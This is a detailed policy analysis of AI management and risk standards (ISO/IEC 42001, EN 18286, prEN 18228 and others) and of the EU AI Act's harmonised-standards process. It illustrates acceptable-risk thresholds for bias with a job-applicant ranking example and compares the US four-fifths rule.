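ISO/IEC 42005 gives organisations guidance on how and when to perform impact assessments and how to document them (IEC, 2025). The contents list in ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) includes directly affected people, system failures, foreseeable misuse, a classification of harms and benefits, and an example of an assessment. Following the standard could prompt the ranking vendor to consider a group it had overlooked, such as people returning to work after an illness, but doing so is optional.

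ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management. According to Dhiman, it adapts ISO 31000, a general standard on risk, to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for what to consider when deciding how much risk they are willing to take, but each organisation makes that decision itself.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, has a 7000 series of standards, parts of which deal more directly with the design of individual systems. IEEE 7000 gives developers a process for turning ethical values into design requirements. IEEE 7001 is closer to a product standard because it defines levels of transparency that a tester can check. IEEE 7003 covers algorithmic bias.

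| Standard | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system | How well each safeguard must work |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing effects on people | Which effects should prevent a release |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certifiers | What results an AI system must achieve |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risk | How much risk is acceptable |
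| IEEE 7000 | A process for building ethical values into a design | Which value wins when two conflict |
| IEEE 7001 | Testable levels of transparency | Which level a particular use needs |
| IEEE 7003 | A process for finding and handling bias | How large a gap between groups is tolerable |

### Why the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality-management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate to support this duty because it already existed and covered similar topics. The European Commission rejected it partly over the meaning of risk and partly over the management system's overall objective.

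ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be positive or negative. Under this definition, a lawsuit, a delayed launch, the unfair rejection of an applicant and unexpectedly high sales can all be risks. Of these, only the harm to the applicant counts as a risk under the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 narrows this difference somewhat by requiring an organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. A note also allows the organisation to use a definition of risk from its own sector, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards. But the organisation still sets the criteria and could, in principle, weigh harm to applicants against its own commercial benefit. The Act makes protecting people a legal duty, whatever the provider's business goals.

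An ISO/IEC 42001 system helps an organisation pursue its own AI objectives responsibly, whereas an Article 17 system must ensure that the provider complies with the Act. The ISO standard requires a commitment to meet legal requirements, but a certificate does not show that a particular product meets them. JTC 21 has written a separate standard, EN 18286, for the Article 17 duty.

The Slovenian standards institute, SIST (2026), has published the ISO text as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The letters EN mark a European standard, but the new name alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

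### The case for certification

Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that critics expect it to do what a product standard does. An organisation cannot apply even a good pass mark if it does not know which AI systems it uses, who is responsible for them or what data went into them. The management system provides this information, and a company that sells many kinds of AI can use the same routines for all of them.

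The Dutch childcare benefits scandal gives this argument some support. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the tax authorities would have had to study the effects on parents, which they never did, and document how they selected their data. An internal auditor might have asked about the use of citizenship years before the data protection authority did. A manager could still have accepted the risk and allowed its use, but there would have been a record of who did so and why.

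Written criteria also bind the organisation to some extent. If Vendor A has set a minimum of 90% and releases a system that reaches only 67%, an auditor can object. This gives buyers a reason to prefer vendors with strict published criteria, although the standard does not require vendors to publish them.

Certification can also be evidence of care if someone sues. Dhiman notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a legal argument that can defeat a claim even if the alleged facts are true. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a vendor managed its AI in an organised way, but much weaker evidence that it treated a particular applicant fairly. A court may learn more from the underlying records, which can also hurt the vendor's case. If Vendor B knew that women had two-thirds of men's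 chances and released the system anyway, its own files would help a claimant prove it.

### Evidence from older management standards

No published study appears to compare how certified and uncertified organisations treat the people affected by their AI. In related research, *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and found that researchers had argued for most accountability mechanisms without measuring their effects. The best available evidence therefore comes from management standards in other fields.

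*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters were far more likely to stay in business. Among the survivors, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment, payroll and average earnings. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot rule out that better-run companies are more likely to adopt the standard.

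Studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, are closer to the AI case. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires an organisation to set and pursue its own objectives but does not fix a level of performance. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers controlled for past emissions, legal compliance and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they studied more than 3,700 facilities and found that certification also improved compliance with government regulations.

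These results are the strongest empirical evidence that a management standard can change conduct without setting limits of its own. But an average can hide large differences between certified organisations. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that some facilities with ISO 14001 certificates put the required practices into daily use much more thoroughly than others. They also found that the thorough facilities performed better environmentally, but outsiders could not tell from a certificate which group a facility belonged to.

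The risk that certified organisations will neglect their documented practices probably applies to AI vendors too. Auditors visit a vendor for a few days a year, and a small team can prepare its records for the visit. Software also changes more easily than a factory, so the version in use a month after the audit may behave differently from the documented one.

The benefits Potoski and Prakash found for ISO 14001 may carry over less well to ISO/IEC 42001. US factories already had to keep air pollution within legal limits, report their emissions and undergo government inspections. Managers who adopted ISO 14001 therefore knew what an improvement would look like, and researchers could check whether it had happened. Vendors of software that ranks job applicants have few such limits to meet, and often only the employer knows whom it interviewed and hired. Certification could therefore improve a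 vendor's records without much effect on applicants. To find out, researchers would need shortlisting results from certified and uncertified vendors, covering the periods before and after certification. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require vendors to publish these results.

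## Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

A vendor can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still decide for itself how well its product must treat people. The EU AI Act limits that freedom by setting legal requirements for every high-risk AI system. These requirements are broad, and the EU expected harmonised standards to supply the detail. By December 2026, only one such standard had appeared in the Official Journal, and it covers how the provider manages its work, not how well the system performs.

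### What the Act requires

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, access to benefits, education and policing. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system that serves as a safety component of a product covered by these laws can also be high-risk.

The main requirements for the system are in Articles 9 to 15, and Article 17 adds a duty for the company behind it. For the vendor of the applicant-ranking system, they mean roughly this:

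| Article | Requirement | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Work out how the ranking could harm applicants and reduce those risks |
| 10 | Data and data governance | Check past hiring records for gaps and bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the system well enough for an authority to assess it |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Build in automatic logs |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Give the employer instructions, including known limits |
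| 14 | Human oversight | Let the recruiter understand, question and override the ranking |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Rank reliably, even if an applicant tries to trick the system |
| 17 | Quality management | Run the company so that the product keeps meeting the rules |

Several of these articles depend on terms that need interpretation. Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy. In the hiring example, a woman's chance of reaching the top 40 was two-thirds of a man's. The vendor has to look for such a gap and deal with it, but no article specifies how large a gap is unacceptable.

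### From the Commission's request to the presumption

The Commission's May 2023 request gave the standards bodies until April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request because the Act had since become law, and extended the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both deadlines.

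After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the European Commission checks it against the Act and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, each cited standard has an annex that maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. European standards bodies call this annex Annex ZA.

The annex is important because the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. If the ranking vendor follows a cited standard on logging, an authority that doubts the logs would have to prove that they fall short of Article 12. The vendor would still have to show by other means that its ranking meets the accuracy requirement in Article 15.

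### When a provider may assess itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. Under Article 43, who carries out the assessment depends on the system's use.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, credit and benefits, the provider assesses its own system. Nobody outside the ranking vendor has to test the ranking before the employer buys it. The vendor checks its quality-management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for the system. It also checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

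The eighth area is biometrics, such as remote facial recognition. A biometrics provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. The Official Journal has not cited a standard for each of the system requirements, so every biometrics provider would need a notified body if the high-risk rules applied today.

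AI in regulated products follows the product's own assessment procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarifies that manufacturers who embed a high-risk AI system do not automatically have to use a notified body. They can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it. The regulation also allows notified bodies already active under those product laws to assess AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. These bodies will need a designation under the AI Act to continue after January 2028, half a year before the high-risk rules for such products begin.

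A provider can also decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its assessment, show it to authorities on request, and register the system. The ranking vendor cannot use this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling.

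Self-assessment makes the lack of standards a more serious problem for applicants. A notified body would at least give a second opinion on what counts as appropriate accuracy. An employer that buys a self-assessed ranking system has only the vendor's opinion, unless it runs its own tests.

### Common specifications

As a fallback, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which are technical rules it writes itself. They carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission may adopt them if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or give too little weight to fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal and none likely to be cited there within a reasonable time. A provider that does not follow the common specifications must justify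 that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, the Commission must repeal the common specifications.

The missed deadlines of 2025 appear to satisfy one of these conditions, but drafts are in progress, so it is hard to argue that no standard is coming. Under common specifications, a public authority would choose the limits, as critics of JTC 21 would like. The Commission would probably have to find its experts among the same small group already drafting the standards.

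### The requested standards and their status

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the main drafts and their titles. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. In October 2026, European Parliament Research reported that every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

| Standard | Subject | Article | Latest recorded stage |
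|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | German comment period ended on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
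| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | German draft edition dated November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development |

The German dates come from the standards body DIN, in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

An older sheet from Portail Qualité lists prEN 18229-1 as a combined draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2 as the draft on accuracy and robustness. In the July 2026 sheet, the combined draft has become three separate ones, and accuracy and robustness no longer appear as a general title. The standard for accuracy is therefore the hardest to find, although accuracy is the requirement for which a pass mark would be most natural. The sheet lists only major projects, so work on accuracy and robustness may continue under another number.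 It does include a draft on evaluating computer vision, but that would not help the ranking vendor.

### What the drafts would settle

In the checklist from its February 2025 review, the Commission called for precise requirements on the product and reproducible tests. Drafts that have since gone to enquiry partly meet these criteria.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft on logging, requires logs that allow an authority to reconstruct how the system was working and verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The provider must also consider whether any harm it has identified would be irreversible and, if so, keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For the ranking vendor, this could mean keeping records well after the employer has filled the job, since a rejected applicant may take months to suspect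 unequal treatment. A tester could check this by asking for the logs of an old ranking and trying to reproduce it. The draft still lets the provider determine how much traceability suits its system.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, covers attacks that conventional IT security may overlook, such as tampering with training data or crafting an input that causes the model to make a mistake. A job applicant could craft such an input by hiding text in a CV that the software reads but the recruiter cannot see. For each type of attack, the draft has clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it. It also has a chapter on testing, with acceptance criteria and exercises in which testers play the attacker. That is close to what the Commission's checklist calls for. But where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider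 can use another measure and justify it in its documentation.

Vendors may not always need this standard. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, so far as its declaration of conformity covers that requirement.

The draft on bias is the most relevant to the gap between men and women in the hiring example. According to DIN, it defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether it comes from data or from the design of the algorithm. The scope includes bias that is unwanted "by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the Act. This wording could let the two companies decide which gaps count. For example, if the vendor's specification does not mention people returning from parental leave, the vendor might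 not look for a gap that affects them. The reference to the Act may prevent this, because Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Whether the standard could require a vendor to change its product will depend on how its requirements connect the companies' specification to the Act.

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, determines how providers judge whether the risk that remains is acceptable, and so affects all the others.

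### How EN 18286 reached the Official Journal

The quality-management standard was the first to finish. JTC 21 sent the draft to public enquiry in October 2025. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported that the enquiry closed at the end of January without the required level of approval. The standard therefore could not skip the formal vote, a shortcut that CEN-CENELEC had just introduced and that this standard might have been the first to use.

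A formal vote followed, and CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* records the standard's approval in June 2026. The standard was published in July. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert reports in *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* that it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, following the publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

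### What EN 18286 requires

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is the enquiry draft of October 2025. The final text may differ in places because the draft did not win enough support. The draft defines basic terms differently from ISO/IEC 42001. It defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, and notes that ISO 9001 includes customer expectations. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, chiefly to people's health or fundamental rights.

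Clause 4 requires the vendor to identify the rules that apply to its product and write a strategy for complying with them. Clauses 5 to 7 cover management responsibilities, quality objectives, and the staff and skills needed to meet those objectives. Clause 8 covers the product's design, testing, data management and documentation.

After release, Clause 9 requires the vendor to monitor the system, control changes to it, supervise suppliers and report serious incidents. These measures should catch changes that an annual audit would miss. Serious incidents include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in a ranking could count, as well as a physical injury. Clause 10 requires the vendor to review how well the whole arrangement works.

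Annex A gives guidance on consulting people about fundamental rights. A note elsewhere in the draft suggests ways to verify that a risk measure works, including consulting potentially affected groups or organisations that represent them, testing in real conditions, and review by independent experts. The ranking vendor could ask a women's organisation or a trade union to look at its test results, but neither the note nor the annex requires it to.

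If the vendor already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it can build on that work, because Annex D shows which clauses of the two standards correspond. The 2026 amendment also lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality-management duty in a simplified way, which the Act originally allowed only for microenterprises.

For the system itself, the draft refers to other documents. The provider can choose to show that it meets each essential requirement through cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. The Official Journal currently cites no standard on accuracy or bias, and there are no common specifications, so the provider is likely to use its own solution and explain why it is good enough.

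Vendor A requires women's chances to be at least 90% of men's, while Vendor B accepts 60%. Vendor B would find its limit harder to defend under EN 18286 than under ISO/IEC 42001, because it would have to explain how 60% satisfies the law and protects applicants' rights. An assessor would still have no agreed figure with which to reject the explanation. EN 18286 also has subclauses on the company's competence and resources, which the Commission's checklist discouraged. The committee is hardly to blame for this focus on the company, since Article 17 itself regulates the company, but it makes the first cited standard the least useful one for establishing whether a system works.

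### Does the presumption cover Article 17?

CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a clearer route to demonstrating conformity, "especially Article 17", but the Act's wording makes this less certain. Article 40(1) grants a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, which ends with Article 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a company that fully follows EN 18286 no presumption that it complies with Article 17.

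The European Commission's own request supports the literal reading, since one of its recitals links the presumption to "the essential requirements set out in Articles 9 to 15". The October 2025 draft also lists the essential requirements as those of Section 2, which do not include quality management. Yet the title of the draft's Annex ZA refers to the essential requirements that the standard aims to cover. The restriction makes some sense, because Article 40(1) applies the presumption to AI systems, whereas a quality-management system belongs to a company.

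But it would be strange for the Commission to request a standard for Article 17, check it against the Act and cite it if citing it had no effect on that article. The self-assessment procedure also treats Article 17 and the product requirements together, since a provider has to verify its quality-management system before declaring its product compliant. In a recital on future standards, the European Parliament and Council refer to the requirements and obligations in Sections 2 and 3, and then to harmonised standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations". This suggests they assumed that a standard could also cover a provider's obligations.

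A court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to change it. The broader reading seems more likely to prevail, because it gives the citation a purpose and nobody has an obvious reason to oppose it. If a provider and an authority went to court, the natural starting point would be Annex ZA, which matches each clause with a provision of the Act. Even a ruling in the provider's favour would establish only that it had an adequate management system, and the provider would still have to prove the accuracy of its ranking.

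### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the Official Journal published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one reason. Member states had also been slow to set up their authorities and the framework for conformity assessment. The Parliament and Council wrote that these delays together had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

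The new dates may leave little time for the standards. EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal about eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. If prEN 18228 took as long after the German comment period, it would be cited in late July 2027, a little over four months before the rules for hiring systems start. A positive enquiry would save the time needed for a formal vote, but a failed one could use up those four months. CEN plans to publish the logging standard at the end of May 2027, and the Commission would then have to review it. The drafts on datasets and conformity assessment are further behind.

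According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), the technical board of the standards bodies postponed all new AI projects not directly linked to the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards are complete. This frees some of JTC 21's capacity for the requested standards.

The 2026 regulation calls on the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. These are to build on the cited AI standards, so a delay to the first set would also delay the second.

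### Was the delay justified?

Small vendors have a practical case for waiting. Without standards, they would have had to decide in August 2026 what accuracy is appropriate, pay lawyers and engineers to defend that decision, and perhaps redo the work when the standard appeared. Large companies could afford this more easily. Authorities in different countries might also have reached different conclusions about the same product. Biometric providers would have been worst off, because they would have needed notified bodies, and many member states had not finished setting up the system for these.

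Opponents of the delay can point out that harmonised standards are voluntary, so the law never needed them to work. The draft of EN 18286 states that the Act's essential requirements support conformity assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards". Providers also knew the requirements from 2024. The delay puts the burden of missed deadlines on people who had no part in missing them. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start also gives vendors longer to release products that may escape the rules. In November 2026, after the postponement, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

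The arguments do not apply equally to every requirement. Accuracy and bias are hard to assess consistently without an agreed method, and the wait may produce one. But the ranking vendor could already do an adequate job of keeping logs, documenting the product and telling the employer about its limits, even if it had to change a few details later. These measures would help an applicant or an authority to investigate a complaint. The EU could have let those duties start in 2026 and postponed the rest. By postponing them all, it gave up more protection than the missing standards required.

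### What protects people until December 2027

The AI Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and cover, with some exceptions, systems that infer employees' emotions at work. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August 2026, when new transparency rules also took effect. These deal mainly with chatbots, AI-generated content and systems that read emotions or biometric features. They would not require anyone to tell a job applicant that an AI system had ranked them in the background.

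Another ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, began on 2 December 2026. A provider whose system is not meant to generate such material can still break the ban if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A recital gives examples, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This ban took effect without a harmonised standard to define what is sufficient, which weakens the argument that the high-risk duties had to wait for one.

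The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to look for discrimination. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually needs data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law tightly restricts. The AI Act already gave providers of high-risk systems a limited legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that legal basis to deployers and to other AI systems, where the use is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. An employer could rely on it to test the ranking system now, although the permission does not require it to.

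Outside the AI Act, people have to rely on older laws. Discrimination law applies whether a recruiter or a program rejects someone. Data protection law limits fully automated decisions, which probably helps the 360 applicants whose applications nobody read more than it helps the other 40. But an applicant who suspects discrimination generally needs some evidence of unequal treatment before the employer has to justify itself. The ranking system's logs might contain that evidence, but the AI Act does not require the vendor to build in logging until December 2027.

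## Who decides how much harm is acceptable

The draft European standard on risk management for AI, prEN 18228, lets the provider decide. In the May 2026 version, its scope requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Vendor A could keep its requirement that women's chances be at least 90% of men's, and Vendor B could keep its 60% minimum, as long as each had followed the prescribed process and had evidence for its figure.

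In a February 2026 summary of the scope, ETUC reported that the document set out methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve an acceptable level of risk. The May scope no longer mentions such methods. CEN plans to publish the finished standard at the end of March 2027, so the wording can still change.

### From hazard to residual risk

The draft, which DIN and other national bodies put out for comment during 2026, takes its method from product safety. The vendor of the applicant-ranking system would go through it roughly like this:

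1. Management adopts a policy for setting acceptability criteria. The vendor then sets criteria for individual risks and for all the remaining risks together.
2. The vendor describes the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and looks for hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Training data from years when employers mostly hired men is one.
3. It estimates each risk from the probability and the severity of the harm.
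4. It compares each estimate with its criteria.
5. It reduces the risks that are too high, following a hierarchy of controls, and verifies that the controls work.
6. It evaluates the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these controls, first hazard by hazard and then overall.
7. After release, it collects information on how the system performs in use and acts on what it finds.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add measures to control the remaining risks, and finally inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. The ranking vendor should therefore try to correct the model first, then ask recruiters to double-check low-ranked women, and finally include a warning in the manual.

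Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. This prevents a provider from measuring a ratio of 67% and then setting the minimum at 65%, but the provider can still choose a minimum of 60% before testing.

The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". So the provider chooses the figure, but is supposed to choose it on society's behalf. An annex covers objective evidence for the criteria, and a note describes consultation as useful for ensuring that different views count when a provider defines the criteria. The draft calls organisations that can represent affected people, such as charities and advocacy groups, "proxies". Its definition of vulnerable groups mentions people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood and people who have recently lost a job, so it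 covers many job applicants.

Providers must also consider the state of the art, which the draft equates with generally accepted good practice. That helps little where no practice is generally accepted. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) criticised the term as so vague that it is circular, because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. They were discussing the Commission's original proposal, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no allowance for cost. Based on experience with medical devices, they predicted that companies would weigh costs anyway and hide the calculation. Some consultants had advised device makers to keep it in a separate document. The final Act requires providers to reduce risks only as far as "technically feasible", but it still doesn't specify how much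 cost can justify leaving a risk in place.

The draft's emphasis on procedure follows from the law it supports. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 requirements and had four specialists classify each one. Only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most required the provider to run a process or produce a document.

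### Why discrimination is harder to grade than injury

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the AI Act is the only EU product law of its type that requires standards to cover fundamental rights. The draft standard prEN 18228 therefore has to fit these rights into a method designed for injuries. It defines harm as damage to health or "interference" with a fundamental right, and includes an annex on setting acceptability criteria for such interference. The draft separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. It also identifies rights that private companies, as well as states, have a legal duty to protect, such as freedom from discrimination in hiring. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

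The difficulty starts with the definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, examine what "combination" could mean. The simplest interpretation multiplies the two and adds up the results for all possible events:

Expected risk = sum of (probability of each event × severity of its harm)

A bicycle helmet's effect on risk can be judged because hospitals count head injuries and doctors agree that a fractured skull is worse than a bruise. A helmet that halves the number of fractures has clearly reduced the risk.

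Adding up harm to individuals can hide discrimination, which shows up when groups are compared. Suppose a ranking system wrongly rejects 40 good candidates. The total is 40 lost interviews whether those rejected are 20 men and 20 women or all women, but in the second case the system is probably discriminatory as well as inaccurate.

Loss of due process fits the formula badly for another reason. An applicant who gets no explanation and no chance to object has lost something even if the rejection was correct. If the employer explains nothing to anyone, the probability is 100%, so the estimate depends entirely on how serious the vendor considers the loss. The draft does recognise this kind of harm, since it counts an interference even if it causes no detriment and the person never finds out.

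Estimating the probability of harm also involves choices. A 1% chance that a faulty ranking will deprive any one applicant of an interview looks small, but among 10,000 applicants a year, about 100 people would lose an interview. Gasiola and colleagues also point out that a provider could equate "never observed" with "impossible". A vendor that collects no data on applicants' sex will never observe a gap between men and women, and on that reasoning it could put the probability of discrimination at zero.

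They still think that rights risks can be graded. Courts already do this when they decide whether one right outweighs another, and they sometimes award money for a violation. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data. Where money is not a sensible unit, assessors can use an ordinal scale, which ranks harms as low, medium or high without measuring how much worse one is than another. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act puts severity first, because it bans some practices however rarely they cause harm. On this reading, a provider would assess severity before probability, and a low probability could not offset a very serious interference.

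An ordinal scale is a good answer to the claim that rights cannot be graded at all, because it can rank shutting women out of interviews as worse than showing them a job advert a day late. But it does not determine whether women's chances should be at least 80% or 90% of men's. Gasiola and colleagues also warn that providers who choose the method can engage in "risk hacking", or picking the interpretation that makes their own system look safest.

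### The four-fifths rule

The United States has had a numerical threshold for unequal outcomes in employee selection since 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies compare how often an employer selects people of each race, sex or ethnic group. If one group's rate is below four-fifths, or 80%, of the most successful group's, they generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The rule applies to any selection procedure, so it can also cover software that ranks applicants.

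Suppose a large employer selects 200 of 500 applicants from one group and 150 of 500 from another. The rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, which is below 0.8. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides the difference in rates by the variation expected if both groups really had the same chance, which here would be 35%:

z = (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 3.3

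The third column of the table shows the hiring example used so far. A smaller employer that selects 20 of 50 applicants from one group and 15 of 50 from the other has the same ratio, but its z is only 1.05. By convention, a z above about 1.96 counts as statistically significant.

| | Large employer | Small employer | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from the first group | 200 of 500 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 24 of 200 men (12%) |
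| Selected from the second group | 150 of 500 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 16 of 200 women (8%) |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Probability of a gap at least this large by chance | About 0.1% | About 29% | About 18% |
| Four-fifths rule | Below | Below | Below |
| Statistically significant | Yes | No | No |

The hiring example has the worst ratio of the three, but chance could explain it because the data come from a single round of 400 applications. If two of the 40 places went to women instead of men, the ratio would be 18 ÷ 22, or 0.82, and the employer would meet the rule. An online platform that selects 40% of 10,000 men and 34% of 10,000 women meets the rule with a ratio of 0.85, even though chance almost certainly doesn't explain the difference.

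Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The four-fifths figure therefore triggers closer examination. An employer below it can still defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says the underlying question about any screening tool is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

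This is closer to a helmet limit than anything in the European drafts is, because anyone with the selection figures can calculate the ratio and compare it with a published minimum. New York City's law on bias audits uses much the same ratio but sets no minimum.

### The rule's present legal standing

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its main backer, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US discrimination law at work. The agency plans to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had not yet issued a final rule but projected one in its agenda for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC says rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The law firm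 Ogletree adds that the agenda describes what the agency intends to do and does not change existing law.

The Justice Department has challenged the reasoning behind the rule. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The office objected that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. It would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the challenged practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would produce a smaller one. *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* (Hill, 2026) reports that civil rights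 advocates fear the opinion will make discrimination harder to prove. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the EEOC's chair has cited the opinion and expects a later proposal to address the issues it raises.

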